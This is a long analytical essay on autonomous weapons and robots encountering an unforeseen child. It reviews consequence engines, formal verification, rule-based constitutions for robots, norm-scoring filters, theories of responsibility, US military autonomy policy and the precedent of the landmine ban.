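Image recognition can fail in subtler ways. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers added markings that looked like ordinary wear to stop signs, and a classifier read every one as a 45 mph speed sign. A second team repeated the test with a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, and it recognised every sign correctly. Galliott and Scholz infer that it would be hard to fool a detector at every angle, range and light level, though they want more research. They also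 propose making the code and images public so that people keep testing them. That would help poorer countries adopt the software, but it would give attackers a copy to practise on.

Their weakest reply concerns an enemy who damages or blinds the seeker. They reason that a humanitarian object would not do this in self-defence, so if the target does, the restraint was unnecessary. This overlooks bystanders. A tank crew that dazzles an incoming missile is a lawful target, but the dazzled missile can no longer detect a child beside the tank.

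### Consequence engines

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot with a consequence engine, which simulates the result of each possible action and rules out those that would harm a person. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how it works in a scenario where a person is walking towards a hole.

The engine contains a model of the robot and its surroundings. Before the robot moves, the engine runs every available action through the model and scores what would happen to the robot and to the person. Staying safe scores 0, a collision scores 4 and falling into the hole scores 10. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the engine allows the safe actions. Otherwise it allows only those with the least bad outcome for the person.

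Suppose the robot is heading for a goal. The model predicts that the person will fall if the robot carries on, for a score of 10, and that the two will collide if the robot moves into the person's path, for a score of 4. The engine therefore sends the robot into the person's path, although it would normally avoid bumping into anyone. The working version on real robots replaced this simple rule with a weighted sum of the distance to the goal, the danger to the robot, the danger to the "humans" and the distance to them.

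The experiments used small, simple robots called e-pucks as both the rescuer and the "humans". The rescuer could only drive towards a "human" and rely on that robot's collision avoidance to turn it away from the hole. The rescuer never fell in, and when one "human" was in danger, it succeeded every time.

With two "humans" in danger, the rescuer saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%. It saved neither in roughly 42%. The result depended on which "human" moved first, on noise and on whether the rescuer had time to reach both. Dennis and colleagues give these percentages without the number of runs, so it is hard to know how much chance affected them. Still, the rescuer did much worse with two "humans" than with one, and a robot that meets one child in a war zone may well meet another.

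A later version ran on Nao, a programmable humanoid robot, and implemented science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws. These require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. According to Nallur, the engine checked the robot's plans every few seconds and set new goals if it predicted a violation. He calls the scoring extremely fragile because a small typing error in the code could reverse the robot's priorities.

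Time is another difficulty. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reports that the e-puck version evaluated all possible actions, while the Nao version sampled a limited set for practical reasons. If the sample leaves out the action that would save someone, the engine cannot choose it. Both versions also relied on simplifying assumptions about how people move and where they are going. Children who chase a ball or freeze in fear would fit those assumptions poorly.

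A consequence engine suits the truck case because it could simulate braking, swerving and driving on, then choose whichever is least bad for the child. Using one on a weapon creates a problem that did not come up in the experiments. The engine puts human safety first, so if it counted every human, an armed robot would never fire at anyone. To make it useful to an army, designers would have to exempt enemy fighters from the scoring, and the robot would still need to tell fighters from civilians before it could run the simulation.

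### What formal verification proved

Dennis and colleagues wanted to know what the engine would do in every situation it could face, not just what a robot did in a particular trial, so they used model checking. In model checking, software explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

The physical world has too many states to check exhaustively, so the checker used a simplified version of the scene, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot believed a human was in danger and a safe path to that human existed, the robot never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

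It could not prove that nobody would ever fall. In some positions the hole lay between the robot and the human, so the robot had no safe straight path. One human never fell, but the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. This happened because the robot first moved to the far corner, the safely reachable square nearest its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. From there, the hole blocked its way back. The robot followed the rules in every decision but still ended up where it could not help. The grid is much cruder than the e-puck experiments, so the probability does not indicate how often a real robot would fail.

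Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for the human and a collision for the robot. That makes 16 possibilities per action and 65,536 in all. In every case, the engine selected an action that it predicted would leave the human in the hole only if it predicted that every other action would too. They proved similar properties for the other outcomes, confirming that the engine followed the intended priority order.

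The proof gives a guarantee about the engine's choices that simulations such as Arkin's cannot. It rules out the reversed priorities that worry Nallur, at least in the code the checker examined. But it does not check the engine's predictions, so it does not protect a child the model leaves out.

The verified engine also simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot detect when a harmless move now will leave it with only harmful moves later. And it treats a given outcome as equally bad in every context.

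Another verified system, ETHAN, chooses between plans for unmanned aircraft in exceptional circumstances. Dennis and Fisher explain that a planner labels each plan with the principles it would break, such as a rule against colliding with people. The checker confirmed that ETHAN picked a plan that broke a principle only when the alternatives were worse. This guarantee depends on the labels, and the planner will not label a plan as dangerous to someone it has not detected.

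### Written rules for robots

For a long time engineers could not give a robot rules in ordinary language, because they had no way to turn English into a program. Now they can use vision-language models, which are trained on text and images and can answer questions about a scene. An engineer can put a list of rules, or "constitution", at the start of the model's instructions and ask whether a proposed action would break any of them.

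Google DeepMind tested this idea with a benchmark called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model proposed a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote acceptable and unacceptable instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the unacceptable ones. Other questions came from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments in 2023, and from ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

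People judged 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the validation set. The main score is how often the model agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. It was 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with human-written constitutions or no constitution.

The team also let a model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and rewriting the rule to handle it. This raised one generated constitution's score from 68.7% to 80.6%. In another example, the process softened Asimov's ban on injuring humans, which would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, into a duty to minimise harm. That makes sense in a hospital, but on a missile it could leave the child less protected, because an absolute ban would forbid the strike, while a duty to minimise harm would allow the machine to weigh her life against others.

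Sermanet and colleagues do not intend these constitutions for uses that require safety guarantees. They recommend that people review every constitution, and they sketch a separate "safety brain" that would block forbidden commands before they reach the robot's body, much as Arkin's governor does. They did not build the complete system.

A second version followed in September 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested large models on 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. The results were uneven:

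| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scenario | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% |
| Judge what effect an action would have on the risk | 74% for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
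| Point only to objects that respect the robot's limits | Models broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were less accurate at recognising danger in video than in text. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, and by less for Gemini. This matters for the truck, which has to rely on its cameras. At 50 kilometres an hour it travels about ten metres in 0.75 seconds, enough to determine whether the child lives. Smaller, faster models, the kind that would fit on board a vehicle, generally scored even lower. These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

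The DeepMind team trained one robot model on only 200 extra pairs of images and limits, which brought its violation rate below that of every major model the team tested. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) interprets the benchmark as evidence that scale alone does not produce an understanding of physical safety. That seems right, although larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

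Both versions of DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark include children. In one scene, a child watches a recycling robot that is told to ignore her and crush the rubbish. In another, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. But the scenes are based on homes, offices, hospital reports, industrial safety standards and fiction, and none of these sources documents real armed conflict. A model that avoids handing hot coffee to a toddler may still fail to recognise her at a checkpoint in the dark. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a separate military autonomy programme also called ASIMOV, but the DeepMind scores do not apply to the systems it studies.

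### Scoring behaviour over time

The robot that trapped itself in the corner of the grid never made a forbidden move. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026) address this kind of failure in *Mechanical Conscience* by scoring whole courses of behaviour. They argue that governors and consequence engines miss small deviations that add up, because they judge individual actions or short plans.

Their method turns each norm into a number φ, which is zero or more when the machine complies and negative when it does not. If a sentry robot must stay 10 metres from people, φ could be the distance minus 10, so at 7 metres it is −3. The total violation at a given moment is

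Ψ = α₁ max(0, −φ₁) + α₂ max(0, −φ₂) + … + αₘ max(0, −φₘ)

where each α is the weight of a norm. A norm that the machine satisfies adds nothing, so good behaviour on one norm cannot cancel bad behaviour on another. A filter then replaces the planned action u₀ with the action u that minimises

(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps the machine close to its plan, and η sets how strongly violations count against an action. A longer-range version adds up the task's expected value over a series of future steps and subtracts the weighted violations. The system also keeps a running total of violations, which Batzorig and colleagues call mechanical guilt. This total can grow at every step, before anyone is hurt, while Arkin's adaptor adds to its guilt score after a strike.

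The filter does not guarantee compliance. Suppose the truck plans to drive at 10 metres per second, and a norm with a weight of 1 limits it to 4 near a child. With η at 4, the formula gives a speed of 8, twice the limit, because slowing down further would depart too much from the plan. The truck obeys the limit only if η is at least 12. Someone has to choose η before the truck sets out, and too low a value lets the truck exceed the limit.

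The running total has a similar weakness, because Batzorig and colleagues allow a discount that makes each later step count for less. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a violation at step 50 counts for about 8% of what it would at the start. An auditor looking at the total might hardly notice that the machine endangered a child late in its mission. Setting the factor to 1 solves this, and there is little reason to choose a lower value for a machine that can kill.

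The design does have one feature that suits encounters with unexpected people. It can add a penalty when its classifier is uncertain whether an action is acceptable, which makes the machine behave more cautiously. If the classifier gives 60% to "acceptable" and 40% to "unacceptable", the uncertainty is 0.4. If it gives 95% to one label, the uncertainty is only 0.05, so the penalty does little to prevent a confident mistake, which would also pass the governor's certainty threshold.

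The evidence so far comes from small simulations. In the most informative one, four agents crossed a shared space over 200 episodes. Without regulation, they came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps. When each agent followed only norms about its own conduct, the figure was 17.9%. Adding norms about the distance between pairs of agents, which described the actual danger, reduced it to 3.1%, and adding a norm for the group reduced it to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Batzorig and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people can specify the norms in advance, and they have not yet compared it directly with an ethical governor.

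### A person on nobody's list

These designs differ in how they would handle a case that no designer anticipated, such as a child pushing a handcart along a dark road. The machine's sensors detect a moving shape, but nobody designed the machine with children and handcarts in mind.

*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) proposes software that checks itself while it runs, to address behaviour that designers could not fully predict. A designer specifies a sequence of events, a property that should hold afterwards, and a countermeasure in case it does not. For example, the truck should slow down within two seconds of an unidentified object entering the road, and if it does not, a backup system applies the brakes.

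| Design | What happens to the child with the handcart |
|---|---|
| Minimal restraint | The strike continues, because she has no emblem, is not surrendering and is not at a listed place. |
| Consequence engine | It protects her if it treats the shape as a person and predicts her path correctly. If it takes her for an object, her injury does not count. |
| Robot constitution | A general rule about human safety covers her, provided the model recognises a person and answers in time. |
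| Scoring over time | A norm that applies to any moving shape protects her. Otherwise she benefits only if the machine is unsure. |
| Run-time self-checking | The countermeasure works if she sets off a condition that a designer chose to monitor. |

Nallur argues that rules fixed in advance work poorly in novel situations. The comparison supports him for rules that name particular things, as those of minimal restraint do, but broad rules work better. A truck that slows down for anything moving on the road will slow down for a child, a handcart or a goat without its designers having to anticipate each one.

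The truck can follow such a rule because it isn't supposed to hit anybody, and stopping for a goat delays it by a few seconds. A missile that aborted for anything moving would be useless against moving tanks, so its designers have to narrow the rule, and each exception they write could leave the child out. Consequence engines and written rules are therefore more promising for the truck than for the missile or the armed sentry. Minimal restraint is the easiest design to add to weapons that armies already have, but to protect this child, its list would have to include people as well as emblems and buildings.

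## The view that only people bear the duty

In all of these designs, people write the rules, set the thresholds and decide where to send the machine. On the second view, only those people and their states owe the child anything. If a sentry robot shoots her, it has not breached a duty, just as a landmine would not have. "The robot must not fire at children" is shorthand for what people must make the robot do and where they must not deploy it.

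"The truck must brake for children" is convenient shorthand, but it obscures who has to act. It combines at least three instructions to people. Engineers have to fit sensors and brakes that can stop the truck in time, testers have to try it on something the size of a child, and a planner has to choose a speed that suits the road. Blaming the truck would excuse a planner who sent it through a village at 80 kilometres an hour.

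Governments have provisionally accepted the legal version of this view. The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems places the law's obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It adds that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" at any point in a weapon's life cycle. The final version of September 2026 reportedly dropped the draft's references to design and development, so engineers' duties may now be less clear than commanders'.

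### Whether a machine can have duties

A thermostat can keep a nursery as warm as a careful parent would want, but nobody thinks it has a duty to the baby. It does not turn on the heating for the baby's sake. Having a duty seems to require the ability to recognise a reason and act on it.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that only follows rules will sometimes go wrong. They also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing could not do it for the right reasons. They compare it to a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys every rule of combat, yet something seems wrong with his killing and with an army that knowingly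 sends him.

A robot has no hatred, so it more closely resembles a soldier who feels nothing and follows the rules out of habit. Many people would be uneasy about that soldier too. But if he spared children more reliably than his decent, frightened comrades did, parents in the war zone might well prefer him. The argument therefore gives a reason against such weapons but doesn't show that it always outweighs the reasons for them.

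It also matters whether a machine decides anything. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO describe a spectrum. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they fired it. People leave more undecided when they lay a naval mine that waits for a certain type of ship, and an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise any "threat" has to interpret that word. The researchers want people to make every decision that affects human values, but admit that the boundary is unclear and depends on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

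The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that autonomous weapons, including those that use machine learning, only "execute processes" on people's behalf and are never agents.

This dispute matters less than it might seem, because the people who sent a future machine would keep their duties even if it could act for reasons and have duties of its own. Similarly, an officer who orders a patrol into a village owes the villagers care even though each soldier in the patrol owes it too.

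### Wood's case against a double standard

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot reliably distinguish civilians from fighters. Wood replies that these critics misread the rule of distinction, which applies to attacks, and that people carry out attacks. Bombs cannot distinguish civilians from fighters either, yet lawyers do not call every bomb indiscriminate. They ask whether a commander may drop a particular bomb on a particular target, and Wood thinks they should ask the same about an autonomous weapon.

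His main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside. He supposes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The commander could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger the office block next door, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. The drone would probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

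Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, since the commander directs both at the same military objective and the drone kills fewer civilians. He adds that the law requires commanders to choose the means that minimise civilian harm, so this commander would have to use the drone unless she needed it for something more important. On this argument, a ban on autonomous weapons could lead to the deaths of cleaners and secretaries.

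Wood also thinks critics exaggerate what the law requires in harder cases. A fighter who wants protection has to express clearly that he is surrendering, so a machine must recognise raised hands or a white flag but need not detect an intention he hasn't expressed. With the wounded, the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman in a trench can see and hear that an enemy is helpless. A pilot strafing the trench cannot, but nobody concludes that aircraft are unlawful for that reason.

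Where fighters wear no uniform, a cautious program would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at soldiers. This would protect the child at the fence unless the sentry mistook her stick for a rifle.

One objection is that the cleaner with the mop is not a bystander, because the drone aims at her. Wood replies that a drone cannot attack anyone, because attacking requires an agent. He treats everything after launch as a process, like the flight of a shell, and says the commander aimed at the command centre, whichever weapon she chose.

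That answer is inadequate. Suppose a soldier went through the building shooting everyone who might be holding a gun. He would kill fewer civilians than the bomb, but he would violate the rule that people whose status is in doubt count as civilians. Under Wood's account, a commander could get the same result from a machine without violating the rule, because nobody makes the individual choices. A defender of this account could reply that the soldier was able to look again, but the drone's designers could have made it do the same, or hold its fire when its identification was uncertain.

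The ICRC's position suggests a better reply. Under it, commanders must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, whoever or whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. Wood's commander can do this because, in the example, she knows which building she is attacking, how many civilians work there and roughly how many the drone will shoot. The commander in the missile case does not know which tank the missile will find or who will be standing next to it, so she cannot compare five deaths with ten.

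Wood accepts that less predictable weapons have fewer lawful uses and that one without limits on time and area could gravely endanger civilians. He and the ICRC also agree that people, not weapons, make the legal judgements. If everything after launch is only a process, the person launching the weapon has to consider everything beforehand, including children who are not there yet. Wood therefore refutes the claim that distinction outlaws autonomous weapons as a class, but he does not show that a commander may launch one over a road that children use.

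### Duties from design to investigation

Many people make decisions about a weapon before it is used near a child. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the path from the political decision to go to war to the final strike into 24 stages. They distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. Planners have time to think, but they do not know exactly who will be there, and the supervisors who can see more of the situation may have only seconds to decide.

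Designers and testers have the most time but the least information. The main American rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so engineers cannot dismiss a child's unexpected presence as bad luck. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or request an operator's input. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

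Testers can't try a sentry on every child, but they can try it on people who are short, crawling or carrying something on their shoulders. The experts' draft also asks states to reduce bias in data sets. Training a robot only on images of adult soldiers would introduce such bias.

Lawyers then review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The GGE on LAWS wants further reviews whenever a modification significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. A reviewer can ask what happens when a person appears where the designers assumed there would be nobody, even though she cannot know which villages the weapon will fly over. She can also limit approval to certain places or targets. Such a limit protects civilians only if the officers in the field know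 about it.

Governments want such reviews to go faster. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

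Ten days may be enough if the information includes tests with people nearby, since a shot at a drone can hit someone on the ground. Under the memo, the services also cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Moving a weapon from a desert base to a town should count as such a change.

Planners decide where the weapon will go, for how long and against what. They cannot list every child who might turn up, so they have to ask what the weapon would do if one did. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a real dilemma of this kind, in which Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of an apartment building and American soldiers did not know whether families were inside. The soldiers could call in artillery, go in on foot or withdraw. A planner who has only an autonomous weapon to send cannot choose to have soldiers go in and look.

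At launch, the commander has to check whether the plan still matches the facts. If the planner assumed an empty road and the latest drone pictures show a bus stop, that assumption no longer holds. Courts would judge her on the information reasonably available to her, a standard that goes back to a war crimes trial after the Second World War. This standard protects a commander who looked and saw nobody, but it should give less protection to one who had a drone overhead and did not look at its pictures.

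A supervisor has a duty to stop the weapon when someone appears, but that duty depends on whether others have given him the means to do so. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions off. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that he needs enough time and information to decide, because otherwise he becomes the scapegoat for design faults. If one operator watches 40 sentries and gets two seconds' warning before one of them fires at a child, whoever set up the system that way is mainly responsible for the failure to stop it.

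After a death, investigators have to find out which of these people could have prevented it. The experts' draft requires states to be able to investigate effectively any incident that may involve a violation of the law of war. That requirement is too narrow for the unexpected child, whose death may be lawful if nobody could reasonably have foreseen her presence. Armies should investigate anyway, because the sensor that failed to detect her will fail to detect other children. Investigators also need the weapon's records, so designers must build recording into it years earlier.

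### Sparrow's responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when a weapon is sufficiently autonomous, there may be nobody we could justly hold responsible for what it does. He considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict what it will do. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target. The machine chose it, but nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who can act beyond their commanders' control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

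One reply to Sparrow is that real weapons are not so independent. Wood argues that an autonomous weapon's actions can be traced to the choices of the person who deployed it, because she can predict them well enough. This argument works for a missile that homes in on radar signals, but less well for the kind of machine Sparrow had in mind, which changes its own behaviour through learning. States could respond by refusing to use such machines. The experts' draft calls for states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field. The ICRC thinks weapons that their users cannot understand or predict may already be indiscriminate by nature.

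Leveringhaus gives a stronger answer, which is that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon knowingly impose a risk. If testers told a commander that a sentry robot misclassifies one person in 500 and she still put it beside a footpath to a school, she cannot excuse herself by saying that the robot chose the victim.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make it. This moves part of the duty from the commander to governments, which have to decide how much risk people in a war zone may be made to bear. Those people have no vote on this, which makes a fair decision harder.

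A treaty can also declare that someone is always responsible, as the experts' draft does. But that doesn't settle Sparrow's question of who could justly be responsible. An army can always find an operator to blame, but blaming him would be unjust if he had only two seconds to decide.

The remaining gap covers only cases in which everyone took proper care and a child died anyway. Such cases already occur with ordinary weapons, for example when a gust of wind carries a shell off course. The state can still tell the family what happened, compensate them and correct the weapon without finding anyone to punish.

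Autonomous weapons may make these cases more common, though, because they divide the work among so many people that each person's part is small. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Armies can reduce it by naming one person responsible for each stage beforehand and recording what that person knew and approved.

### United States policy

The American directive assigns many of these tasks to specific offices. It does not prohibit any particular weapon system, as an official told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each strike, because a commander can apparently exercise the judgement before launch, as long as it is appropriate to the weapon and the mission.

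Under the Department of Defense's rules, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets", consistent with what commanders and operators intend. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that protect bases or ships by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

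The three cases fare differently:

| Case | Does the senior review apply? |
|---|---|
| Missile searching a road for tanks | Yes. An operator has chosen only a type of target, and the missile is not defending a base or vehicle. |
| Armed sentry that may fire at people | Yes. The exemptions cover weapons used against objects. |
| Unarmed supply truck | No. The whole directive excludes unarmed vehicles. |

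The truck may still have to satisfy other safety rules, but the best-known American policy on military autonomy does not protect a child in front of it. For armed systems, the directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. That is fair, but the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable, so the officials who approve each weapon have to decide how many unintended engagements to accept.

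The policy is now under revision. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 update as the latest. On 5 June, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and apparently no new version had been publicly announced by December, so the 2023 text may still be in force.

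Michael Horowitz, who helped write the earlier policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw much more continuity than change in the memorandum. Two of its provisions still affect who bears the duty. One keeps commanders and agency heads accountable, but it concerns Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Foreign civilians depend on the other, a more general requirement that AI operate within the law.

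The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system American forces depend on. A supplier that discovered its software was mistaking children for fighters could warn the Pentagon and offer a correction, but it could not unilaterally switch the software off.

Other documents point towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revised manual on choosing targets, approved in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

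A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The statement describes current practice, while the manual's chapter is about the future. It is still a stronger assurance than the one in the directive, which expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets on their own.

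Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which was expected to take about a year to create, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. On 30 November, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan brings operators and entrepreneurs together and moves decisions closer to frontline units, so engineers might hear sooner about a weapon that endangers civilians. But the people checking the weapon could also end up working beside those who most want to use it.

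Written duties help only if people carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The division that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

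Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and not all of them are weapons. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a child nobody expected at the design stage may first appear in field reports, and someone has to read them.

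## The view that autonomous weapons must be kept away from people

Monitoring, legal review and careful command all leave open the possibility that an autonomous weapon and a child end up in the same place. Supporters of the third view want to rule that out. They argue that if nobody can trust a machine with an unexpected person, governments should ban weapons that select people as targets and allow other autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present.

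Under this view, a commander does not have to answer the hardest question, how well a robot can tell a child from a fighter in the dark. Instead she has to know whether her weapon is of a permitted kind and whether anyone lives nearby, and both are easier to check. But armies would give up some uses that would have harmed nobody, and perhaps some that would have saved lives.

### Mines as a precedent

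An anti-personnel mine is a crude autonomous weapon that explodes when somebody steps on it, touches it or comes close. Its target profile is often just a weight. If a mine's threshold is 10 kilograms, a four-year-old will set it off as surely as an infantryman. If the maker raises the threshold to 40 kilograms, the child can walk over it safely, but her mother cannot. No threshold separates soldiers from civilians, because many civilians weigh as much as soldiers.

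The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counts casualties each year in its Landmine Monitor. The 2026 edition recorded 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, a five-year high, and 84% of them were civilians (Los Angeles Times, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, 2026). Children made up half of the civilian casualties of known age (Arab News, *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says*, 2026). Arab News says this was the second consecutive year at that level, although Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) gave 46% for 2024. The overall share since 1999 is 36%.

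Not all of these casualties are evidence against weapons that select their own targets, since the total includes casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode on impact. But improvised mines set off by the victim caused 1,530 casualties, more than any other type of device. The children's share also partly reflects how young the population is in countries such as Afghanistan.

The Monitor gives other reasons too. Children play outdoors, go to the fields with relatives and help look after livestock. They are more likely than adults to pick up an explosive, out of curiosity or bravado or because it looks like a toy. Any safeguard that relies on people keeping their distance will therefore work worst for children. A motionless robot beside a fence might attract a curious child in the same way.

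Governments first tried to make mines safer. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted mines on land, and a stricter 1996 version also required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. By 1997 most states had concluded that these rules were not enough for mines set off by a person's presence or contact, and the Mine Ban Treaty outlawed them. It left anti-vehicle mines legal, along with mines that a watching soldier detonates.

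The treaty makes no exception for mines that switch themselves off after a set time. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but while the mine is active, it is no better at recognising a child than a mine without a timer.

Critics of the analogy can reply that a pressure plate measures almost nothing, while a sentry robot has cameras and might one day identify people well. Most autonomous weapons would also run out of power within hours or days, while mines last for years. That is one reason mine casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, as families came home after the fall of the Assad government. Because of these differences, the mine ban does not by itself prove the case for banning armed robots. But governments spent 17 years trying to regulate land mines with fences, markings and timers before most of them gave up on that approach for anti-personnel mines.

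### A ban under pressure

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all near Russia, have left the mine ban treaty, citing regional security. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Ukraine is still a party but has tried to suspend the treaty during its war with Russia, a move the Monitor considers unlawful. Ukraine has used 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones. Lebanon recently joined the treaty, which covers 162 states.

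Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the 2025 casualty toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Five states withdrew from the mine ban when they thought they might need the weapon, and the two countries with the most casualties, Myanmar and Syria, had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons might fail in the same ways. But the mine ban has still helped, and the ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since governments adopted it.

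In the ICRC's view, the most successful bans covered weapons that armies had not yet fielded. Its examples are certain exploding bullets, which states renounced in 1868, and blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995. No army had to give up something it relied on, so full compliance was possible. The chance to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people before armies field them may be passing. In a joint statement in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots warned of growing reports that armed forces were already testing and deploying autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

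### What the ICRC proposes

The ICRC's 2025 position paper calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, and on those designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, the area they cover, how long they stay active and how many strikes they make. Armies could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with a supervisor able to switch them off or, where that is not feasible, a mechanism that makes them destroy or disable themselves.

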